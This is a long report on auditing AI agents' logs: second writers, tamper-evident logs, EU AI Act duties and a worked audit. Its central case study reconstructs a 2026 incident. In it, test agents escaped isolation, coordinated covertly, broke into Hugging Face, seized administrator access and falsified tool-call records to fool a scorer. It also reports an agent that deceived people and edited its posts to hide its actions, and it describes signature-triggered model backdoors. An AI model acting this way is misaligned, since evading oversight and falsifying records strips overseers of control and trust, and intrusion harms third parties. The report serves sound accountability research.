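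The last row of the table needs a different kind of correction. The scoring program that the researchers had committed to in advance could not properly read one harness's database export, so it found only three of that harness's eight omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the program found all eight, which gives a total of 52 rather than the 47 found by the original method.

If the 84 records were independent, a perfect score with no false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 agent runs a day would face about 350 false alarms.

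The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence from the same record, and all succeeded, because the check tests whether the ledger contains a sentence but not how many times. This could matter a great deal, since a true report that all tests passed becomes false if a harness repeats it after a later test has failed.

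After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter version of the check that lets each item in the ledger match only once. It caught all of the next 50, including 19 that reused text. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, which the original check had passed.

### What the second writer depends on

The harness must not be able to write to the ledger or reach the model without going through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues enforced this by giving the harness its own database account and a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No other connection succeeded. In their earlier runs, the harness shared the monitor's database account, so a malicious harness could have forged ledger entries.

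The design also assumes that the operator is honest, which is a serious problem for an auditor who mainly suspects the operator. Whoever owns the database can remove its protections and rewrite the ledger. The second writer in this study is independent of the harness, but the same company runs both.

The model provider can supply outside evidence if it keeps its own copies of requests and replies. In the GPT-5.5 runs with three harnesses, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. The researchers fetched the first set within 24 hours, so an auditor who arrives months later can't count on finding copies. An operator that runs its own model has no outside provider to ask.

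A harness could also give the same false result to both the model and the record. The researchers modified a harness so that when a test failed, it replaced the output with a passing result before the model or the record received it. The proxy then logged the false result as ordinary traffic. The environment side revealed the change because it had recorded each program's exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. It flagged all 11 runs in which the harness had falsified results and none of the 14 runs in which it had not.

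However, an exit code contains very little information. If the harness changes a name or an amount in the last tool output and the program ends normally, neither record will show the change. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, since no other party can confirm them. A match shows only that the model produced a statement. If the model falsely claimed to have checked something, the claim will appear in both records.

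All the tests involved short programming tasks. For an agent that sends customers' emails, the second writer would have to record deliveries. A mail gateway, the server that outgoing email passes through, usually does this already.

### Two histories that leave the same records

Zhao gives a general argument for why an auditor needs such a record. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent's log contains emails *a* and *b*, both approved. In one possible history, *w₁*, the agent sent only those two. In another, *w₂*, it also sent email *c* without approval and did not log it.

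The log is the same in both histories, so *R*(*w₁*) = *R*(*w₂*), where *R* is everything the auditor can read. Any fixed rule for reaching a verdict must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in *w₂* and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w₁*, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

Signing the log or having a witness store the log heads does not help, because the log entries are identical in the two histories. The auditor needs a record that would differ between *w₁* and *w₂*, such as a gateway log that contains *c*.

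Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the gateway shows that the agent sent *c*, and a complete log of approvals contains none for *c*, the claim is false whatever else happened in March. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out any unrecorded violation, so she needs independent evidence that covers all the agent's emails and must then find an approval for each one.

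Sampling can reduce the second part of that work but not the first. An email that the agent never logged cannot appear in a sample from the agent's log, so she has to draw the sample from the gateway's log and look for the matching entries and approvals. Zhao does not discuss sampling. An auditor who used it could say only that violations were probably rare.

The argument assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Aider's false logs show that a harness can do both. Without this assumption, a company's own records still cannot support its claim, since dropping it only adds possible histories. But a refutation that relies on the agent's log to show that the agent acted becomes weaker, because an intruder or a disgruntled employee could have added the incriminating entry. The auditor should therefore check that entry against the gateway's records.

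### Three logged emails and four delivered

Zhao applies the argument to an invented company whose agent reads documents and emails them. The company says that a person approves every external email, which is too vague to check. Zhao replaces this with the narrower claim that, before the agent sent each external email with an attachment in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the exact attachment, identified by its digest.

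The case covers four emails. Three systems hold the relevant records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries and computes the digest of every attachment.

| Email | Agent's log | Other records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Refers to an approval | The server and gateway records match the recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
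| tx-23 | Refers to a confirmation in the agent's chat window | The gateway shows delivery, and the server's complete log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Refers to no approval | The server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The fourth email | No entry | The gateway shows delivery from the agent's account, and the server has no matching approval | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, which shows only that the interface registered a click under someone's account. The server's approval would have listed the recipient and the attachment.

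The fourth email is harder to judge. The gateway shows four deliveries, but the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification with only three entries. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route it did not log. The log may have lost the entry, or someone could have rebuilt the whole chain without it, since nobody outside the company held a log head. Or an employee may have used the agent's account, in which case the claim does not cover the email.

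The auditor should therefore ask which program connected to the gateway to send the email. If it was the agent, the missing approval is a second violation and the agent's log is incomplete. If it was an employee's mail program, the claim about the agent is unaffected. Without that information, she can report the mismatch but cannot say what caused it.

The lost log behind tx-31 points to a weakness in these rules. A complete approval log can reveal an operator's violation, but if the operator loses the log, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. An auditor could go further and agree with the operator in advance that a missing record counts against the operator. Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real system, so it is unclear how often auditors would reach "undecidable".

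### When the independent record has gaps

The argument also assumes that the independent writer accurately records everything that passes through it. Even a large company with no reason to hide anything can fail at this. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs it collects for its cloud customers.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that a fix Microsoft released for its log collection service triggered a bug in the monitoring programs that upload log data. Some of these programs malfunctioned from 2 September. Microsoft noticed on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a workaround, which only partly solved the problem. Some of the data is permanently lost. The affected records included sign-ins, security alerts and the history of files signed with one of Microsoft's signing services.

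Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by Business Insider, that the fault affected only log collection and that the services stayed up. People therefore kept signing in and signing files while some of the records disappeared. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had informed all affected customers, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from the company.

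An auditor who treated these logs as complete could have accused an honest operator. If an approval depended on a sign-in during those weeks, the sign-in may have happened even if the log doesn't show it. The auditor should ask how the independent writer would detect that it had lost entries. For example, if each source numbers its entries before sending them, a jump from 1,204 to 1,377 shows that 172 entries are missing, though not what they contained.

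The other assumption is that nothing bypasses the gateway. A mail gateway records email, but an agent that can run programs or open web pages might upload a document to a website instead. OpenAI's agents found such a route in July 2026 through the company's internal package repository. The auditor can limit her conclusion to emails that passed through the gateway. If she wants to cover everything the agent sent, the operator has to block every unrecorded route, as Dai and colleagues did with their closed network.

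She also has to consider who runs the gateway. In Zhao's example, the company's IT department supplies the delivery log and another internal team supplies the approvals. If those teams are independent of the people who run the agent, that is enough for an internal audit. But an outside auditor who is suspicious of the company needs at least one record that the company cannot edit.

In June, her best source may be the people who received the agent's emails. She can ask customers for the messages they got between March and June and look for each one in the agent's log. If a message is missing from the log and she can confirm that the agent sent it, the log is incomplete. But she can only ask people she knows about, so she would miss an unlogged email to a stranger unless the gateway recorded it.

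## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from imperfect logs

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the company's internal package repository. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

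*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. The three investigators were in much the same position as the auditor in June. Nearly all their evidence came from the company they were investigating, and the agents had tried to falsify that evidence.

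### What OpenAI handed over

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They obtained two large sets of records.

One was a copy of the agents' main message board. The part of the repository that the agents used held about 20 million entries, including 1.2 million that began with "zz", the agents' own marker for messages. These marked entries contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and most of the files were split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators worked directly only with the marked entries, but they and an OpenAI researcher also looked at the remaining 18.8 million and found nothing that resembled deliberate communication.

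The other set contained about 1,300 transcripts. Each records one agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and many are millions of tokens long.

The investigators could not test their explanations by rerunning the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

OpenAI also limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of message boards during training in May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as the week of the attack. That is narrower than the formal scope but a fair description of the evidence, nearly all of which dates from 7 July or later.

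### Tracing messages back to transcripts

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts in two batches. It had chosen them by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in, a method that tends to find what the company already knows about. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and on their second visit tested whether the set was complete.

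The test compares messages on the board with the agents' transcripts. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it. A message with no matching action therefore points to a missing or incomplete transcript.

1. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files.
2. For each message, an AI program searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote it.
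3. The share of messages that it could trace gave an estimate of how much of the activity the transcripts covered.

In the first sample, 15 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the program found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

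OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data because assembling it would take substantial time. After these results, it collected a much larger set, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address followed by the "zz" marker. Outsiders can judge a rule this simple because they can work out which agents it would miss.

The rule produced 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. The investigators drew another 100 messages and got a very different result.

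| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, or its script, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts have gaps. Some end too early, and others lost their latest part when the agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran, reset. A separate estimate put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with this.

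These conclusions are reasonable, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval is about 95% to nearly 100% for the share of messages traced to an agent (99 of 100), and about 86% to 97% for the share traced to an action (93 of 100).

The test also can't detect anything missing from both sets of records. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the repository, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. Agents also shared files through outside services and through datasets on Hugging Face. Both sets of records came from OpenAI, so a company that wanted to hide an agent could have removed the agent's transcript and messages together. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and its own larger test confirmed how incomplete its first selection was.

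### False entries in the transcripts

In the larger set, the investigators also found falsified tool calls, which they had missed on their first two visits. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such calls, in which the transcript did not show what the agent had really run or what the command had returned.

The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions they had reached by cheating. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, and estimates based on looser criteria were around half. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

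All the falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests. In one transcript, the recorded output was a test word that the recorded command could not have produced. But the 7% is a minimum, because the AI program that searched for falsified calls missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

The investigators could not rule out more extensive falsification, since a good enough forgery would leave no trace in the transcript. They argued that it was unlikely because a forgery that hides itself completely is much harder to produce than the crude tests, and if agents had progressed from one to the other, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the searches being able to recognise such attempts.

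Agents also tried to alter existing entries in their transcripts. Many edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators received, because OpenAI recorded those through a different mechanism. The investigators found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier entry in those transcripts, but they could not rule it out.

### Times, later access and OpenAI's word

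The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time.

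That makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the test reveals little about accuracy in long stretches without any. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were off by a few minutes at most. The overall sequence of events is probably right, but the order of two actions a minute apart is often uncertain.

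OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran the repository, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators sometimes saw agents try this in the transcripts, but saw no attempt succeed. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

Some evidence was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh one because an agent had gained administrator access to it on 26 June. OpenAI says the replacement erased all the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement, and had to trust OpenAI that they were missing no critical steps between those dates and that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. They noticed no sign of removals.

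### An analyst from the same family

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

The analysing agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case,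 replied that the first might have overstated how concerning it was.

Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was mostly "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The published report also states that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception by their own tools. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness in their tests, where a model repeated a claim that a harness had made up as if the agent had reported it.

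The counts of messages and agents are more reliable than the descriptions of motives because they come from fairly mechanical searches. For example, an AI program labeled 97 of 100 agents as having joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, and nobody had time to check those labels carefully. Using a second model, from another company, to read the same logs would have been an easy precaution, though it could also have made mistakes.

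### Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's report

Hugging Face was able to investigate the attack from its own side and disclosed it days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that Hugging Face detected "a swarm of tens of thousands of automated actions". Safety filters on proprietary AI models blocked its requests for help with the forensic analysis, so it used a Chinese model instead. The same kind of filter hindered Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI until OpenAI switched it off for them.

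Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions. The company found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. That finding holds only if the logs captured all of the agents' access to customer content. The agents had gained sweeping privileges on some of Hugging Face's systems, but no evidence has emerged that they altered its logs.

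These records are valuable because OpenAI did not write them. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding their access revoked, so the two companies' evidence agrees on at least one important point. But Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline mainly for technical details of the attack. Matching the timeline's 17,600 actions against the transcripts would have been a stronger test of completeness than comparing two sets of OpenAI's records.

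Hugging Face also could not have learned from its logs why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said that its models were trying to get the answers to the test. The transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, suggest that most of the agents focused more on how the scorer worked.

On 26 August, the same day the outside investigation came out, OpenAI published its own technical report, which covers the whole two months in less depth. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed by late May that the models had reached the open internet, and that the company acknowledged some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. So at least some of the warning signs were visible in May, and the company failed to respond to them properly.

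The findings of the two investigations do not independently confirm each other, though news reports such as Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* present them side by side. Both investigations used OpenAI's data, OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigators' work, and those investigators did not see or check OpenAI's report before it came out.

### The dispute over access

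Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the published text. It also decides whether to invite the same investigators again, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

The agreement left out important subjects. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded OpenAI's security and its plans for repair. In July, before the terms existed, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

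Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. For example, OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and they paraphrased others. They also credit OpenAI with bringing them in during its own investigation, answering their questions freely and sharing more data when they asked.

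Both sides are largely right. The critics' points about scope are convincing, and an investigation whose subject can edit the report falls well short of what "independent" usually means. But the investigators published their doubts with their findings, so readers can see how far to trust each one. They seem to have obtained the larger set of transcripts because they were willing to report that the first was incomplete. OpenAI has continued to work with them to some extent. METR lists a later project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system for weaknesses.

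### What better logs would have changed

Nobody has tested how the investigation would have gone with better records, so the following is an inference from how the methods work. It assumes either that OpenAI had kept its transcripts and the repository's request records in a tamper-evident log, with an outside witness holding the log heads, or that a second writer had separately recorded the agents' actions.

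| Gap | Log with an outside witness | Second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible edits to the board before 20 July | Exposes changes to any entry that a saved head covers | Keeps the original messages |
| Falsified tool calls | No help, because the entries were false when written | Shows what the agents really ran |
| Activity lost in resets | Exposes the loss only if the entries had reached the log | Keeps its own copy |
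| No times for single actions | Places each entry between two heads | Records the time of each action |
| OpenAI's word that it removed nothing | Lets outsiders check each transcript against a head | Helps only if OpenAI does not control it |
| Messages on outside services | No help | Records connections that pass through it, but not what happens on other companies' machines |
| Limits on dates, questions and publication | No help | No help |

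The witness would have been most useful for questions about OpenAI's own conduct. For example, the investigators could have learned from the number of entries how many transcripts existed, and drawn a random sample from all of them instead of starting with OpenAI's selection.

The second writer would have dealt with the falsified tool calls, but only if the agents could not reach it. Keeping it out of reach would have been difficult, because the agents gained administrator access to other parts of OpenAI's systems. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, and this incident supports that view. A second writer on the same network, under the same administrator accounts, might well have become another target.

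Neither method would have shortened the transcripts or made the AI analysts more reliable, although mechanically comparing two records would have reduced the reading. Even a perfect log of what the agents did in May would have been little use to the investigators, because OpenAI had agreed to let them look only at June and July.

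## What the law and auditors require

OpenAI could choose which weeks outsiders examined because it had invited them. A public authority with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, and the EU's AI Act will give European authorities access to the logs of some AI systems. However, the Act does little to ensure that those logs are complete or unaltered.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in the products listed in Annex I, such as lifts. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

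The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help people spot risks, monitor it in use, and identify a possible substantial modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. Replacing the approved model with a heavily quantised one could well count.

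Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events to log.

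Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and Article 26 (in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires the same of deployers. The minimum is six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Six months would be enough for the auditor's visit in June. But if she returned in October with a new question about March, the company might have lawfully deleted that month's logs. The duty covers only logs that the AI system generates. The mail gateway's delivery records, which she needs to find unlogged emails, come from a different system, so these two articles don't seem to require anyone to keep them.

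The cybersecurity duty in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, this includes measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. Signing model files and checking them before loading are natural ways to help meet this duty. But an operator that swaps its own model is not an unauthorised third party, and editing a log afterwards doesn't obviously alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

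None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log, an outside witness or a second writer. A regulator could reasonably argue that Article 12 implies some protection, because it requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that the operator can rewrite provides little traceability. A company could reply that the article only requires the system to be able to record events, and that an ordinary text file is enough. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the article, which could settle the question.

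### Dates and powers

The logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, citing late technical standards as one reason.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The exemption gives companies a reason to claim that an old system has not changed. A manifest signed and timestamped before the relevant date would help a regulator test that claim, though matching digests would show only that the files in the manifest are unchanged. Without a manifest, the regulator might have to rely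 on the company's own account of its updates.

Once the duties apply, a national authority can demand access to the logs a provider controls, but it must give reasons. The amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. The office can order inspections and fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

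The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but companies may need to keep logs for only six months. In the third year, the Office could still have the power to fine a company that had lawfully deleted the best evidence of its violation, and the deleted logs could not be recovered from saved log heads.

These powers belong to public authorities, so a private auditor gets only the access her contract grants. Zhao notes that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of. An agent that reads customers' documents and sends emails may fall outside the rules entirely.

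### Logging standards and an internet draft

Technical standards could make the logging duty more specific. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has recognised under the Act, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European logging standard may therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12.

That standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its submission for enquiry as 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date. During enquiry, national standards bodies comment on a draft. The same listing marks the standard as not yet harmonised. In late September, Zhao found it listed as "under approval".

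According to a summary by VDE, a German engineering association, the draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what to tell deployers in the instructions. It also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was in its final draft stage in September. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes the standard as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging. Neither summary mentions tamper evidence or an independent record, but the full texts may include them.

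In September 2026 an IETF working group issued a draft called AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which covers how AI agents identify themselves and get permission to act. Zhao quotes a much clearer requirement from it: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The draft has no legal force. It applies only to people who choose to implement it, and the working group may still change it.

A log that follows this rule could still lack the facts an auditor needs. Zhao reports that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore contain every required field and pass every hash check without showing who received a confidential contract.

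The draft is stricter about approvals. Under it, a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not authorization by itself and must be tied to a permission from a separate server. Zhao wants future guidance to go further by asking every company to name a second writer for each kind of consequential action and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's.

### Cryptographic records in court

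Courts in the EU and the US give some weight to cryptographic evidence. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which governs electronic signatures and related services, has covered electronic ledgers since 2024. A ledger counts as "qualified" if a supervised provider runs it and it meets certain conditions, such as making any later change to the data immediately detectable. The law then presumes that its records are intact and in correct chronological order, and anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence.

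The presumption does not cover whether the records are true. Dai and colleagues made a programming agent's log claim that all the tests had passed, although the model had never written this. If the agent had sent that log straight to a qualified ledger, a court would presume that nobody had changed the false claim since the ledger recorded it.

A company can also use qualified electronic timestamps to give its log heads legal weight without putting the whole log in a ledger. The same regulation presumes that such a timestamp shows the right time and that the data it covers are intact. A log head timestamped on 31 March would make it hard to argue that the company wrote the March log in June, though it would not rule out a fork.

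Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let parties in US federal courts authenticate copied data without calling a witness. Instead, a qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of hash values, shows that the copy matches the original.

If an auditor copies an agent's log from the operator's server and certifies that the digests of the copy and the original match, the court can accept that her copy is the file that was on the server that day. The certification doesn't show whether the operator edited the file before she copied it, and the other side can still object that the contents are hearsay or wrong.

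Logs become weaker evidence if the agent under investigation can edit them. A legal commentary on Mondaq discusses a case that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August 2026. In a cybersecurity test with real internet access, an agent created fake accounts to make it look as though other people supported its work, and messaged real people to get them to run malicious code. After a human reviewer challenged its proposed change to a software project, it edited its earlier public posts to look harmless. The commentary advises companies to ask whether agents need write access to systems that may later hold evidence and, if so, whether there is an independent log that nobody can edit.

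### How much honesty an audit assumes

An audit takes less work if the auditor can assume the company is honest. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed four "AI assurance levels" in January 2026. They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company.

In the running example, an auditor who trusts the operator could hash the files it supplies, read its log and finish within days. That would catch an outdated model or a careless update. An auditor who thinks the operator may be lying needs evidence from other parties, such as attestation reports that customers saved, log heads from a witness, and delivery records from a gateway the operator doesn't run. She has to arrange for most of it before the audit period begins, because nobody can create it afterwards.

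Mondaq's commentary suggests a trial run to find out which records are missing. The company picks one important task that an agent performs and tries to answer these questions from records alone. Which model and configuration ran? Which credentials and tools did the agent use, and whom did it contact? Which actions needed approval? Which records can someone edit, and which would still exist after 90 days? If the auditor does the trial run in March, the company still has time to start keeping the missing records.

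### An audit in six steps

Suppose that on 1 March the auditor and the company agree on what she will check in June. The company will send log heads to an outside witness every hour, and a separate firm will run the mail gateway. The figures in this example are invented.

1. She fixes the claims. "Our agent is safe and fully logged" is too vague to test, so she and the company agree on three narrower claims covering 1 March to 31 May: the approved model wrote every answer, nobody changed the log afterwards, and the log contains every email that the agent sent. For each claim they write down which records will settle it, who keeps those records, and what would count as a violation. Zhao takes this step from ISAE 3000, an international standard for professional auditors. Under that standard, an auditor must ask before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable.

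2. She obtains the expected values independently. She has the digests of the weights, tokenizer, configuration, system prompt and serving code from her own March tests, and has calculated the root hash that attestation reports should contain. She gets the public keys of the chip maker and the witness directly from them. Beshane's verification program follows the same principle, and never trusts a key just because it arrived with the signature.

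3. She checks what is running. In late May, before she tells the company when she will visit, she collects answers through an ordinary customer account. In June she hashes the supplied files, which match her March digests, and uses them to score those answers and others that customers saved in March and April. All fit the approved model. Some customers' software began saving attestation reports on 1 May, and every saved report shows the expected root hash.

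4. She checks the log against the witness. Hourly heads for 92 days should total 2,208, but the witness has only 2,202, because none arrived for six hours on 12 April. She gets the heads from the witness, not from the company, and recomputes each one from the log. All 2,202 match.

5. She reconciles the log with the gateway's records in both directions. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between completeness and occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened. To test completeness, she looks for each of the gateway's 6,240 deliveries in the agent's log and finds 6,235. To test occurrence, she looks for each of the log's 6,236 emails in the gateway's records and finds all but one.

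6. She reports what she found and what she could not decide.

The gateway recorded that three of the five emails missing from the log were sent from the agent's server with credentials that only the agent held, so the agent sent them and the log is incomplete. For the other two, the gateway recorded only the account, which employees also use. The email that appears only in the log coincides with a gap in the gateway's entry numbers. The agent may have sent it while the gateway was losing records, or the log entry may be false.

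| Claim for 1 March to 31 May | Finding | What would settle more next time |
|---|---|---|
| The approved model wrote every answer | Supported for May requests with saved attestation reports, undecidable for the rest | Customers' software that checks and saves a report for every session from the first day |
| Nobody changed the log afterwards | Supported for each entry from the time a saved head covered it, undecidable before then | More frequent heads, and an alert when one is late |
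| The log contains every email that the agent sent | Contradicted by three emails | A gateway that refuses emails from the agent without a matching log entry |

The answers from March and April are worth mentioning in the report, but they don't settle the first claim because they only make wholesale substitution unlikely. On the second claim, because of the missing heads, someone could have changed entries from 12 April for up to seven hours without detection, rather than the usual one hour.

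Three missing entries out of 6,240 contradict the claim that the log contained every email. The company may object that so few are trivial, and the failure could be minor, but the missing emails may be the ones someone wanted to hide. The auditor should therefore find out what those emails contained and why the agent didn't log them. She should report the gateway's lost records separately.

She should also state the assumption behind each finding. The finding about May assumes that nobody forged the attestation reports, which someone with physical access to the servers might be able to do. The one about the log assumes that the witness didn't collude with the company, and the one about emails assumes that the gateway's records of the three deliveries are accurate. A reader who doubts an assumption can then tell which finding to set aside.

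## Why an intact system can still be unsafe

Suppose the June audit had found nothing wrong. The files matched, every session had an attestation report with the expected root hash, and the log agreed with both the witness and the gateway. The auditor could then support the first five statements on the ladder, but they don't imply the last one, that the system behaved safely. The approved model might have been harmful in March, or something she did not check might have changed how the service behaves. Her tests might also have missed situations that came up in use, and she might misjudge what the log describes.

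### A backdoor that was already there in March

If the model already had a backdoor when it was approved, a matching digest only confirms that users are still getting the model with the backdoor. The auditor has to find the backdoor by testing or inspecting the model, which is infeasible for some models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount, and sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

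One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures.

1. The company creates a key pair and adds a component containing the public key to the model.
2. The component checks whether certain inconspicuous digits in an application form a valid signature on the rest of it.
3. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise the original model decides.

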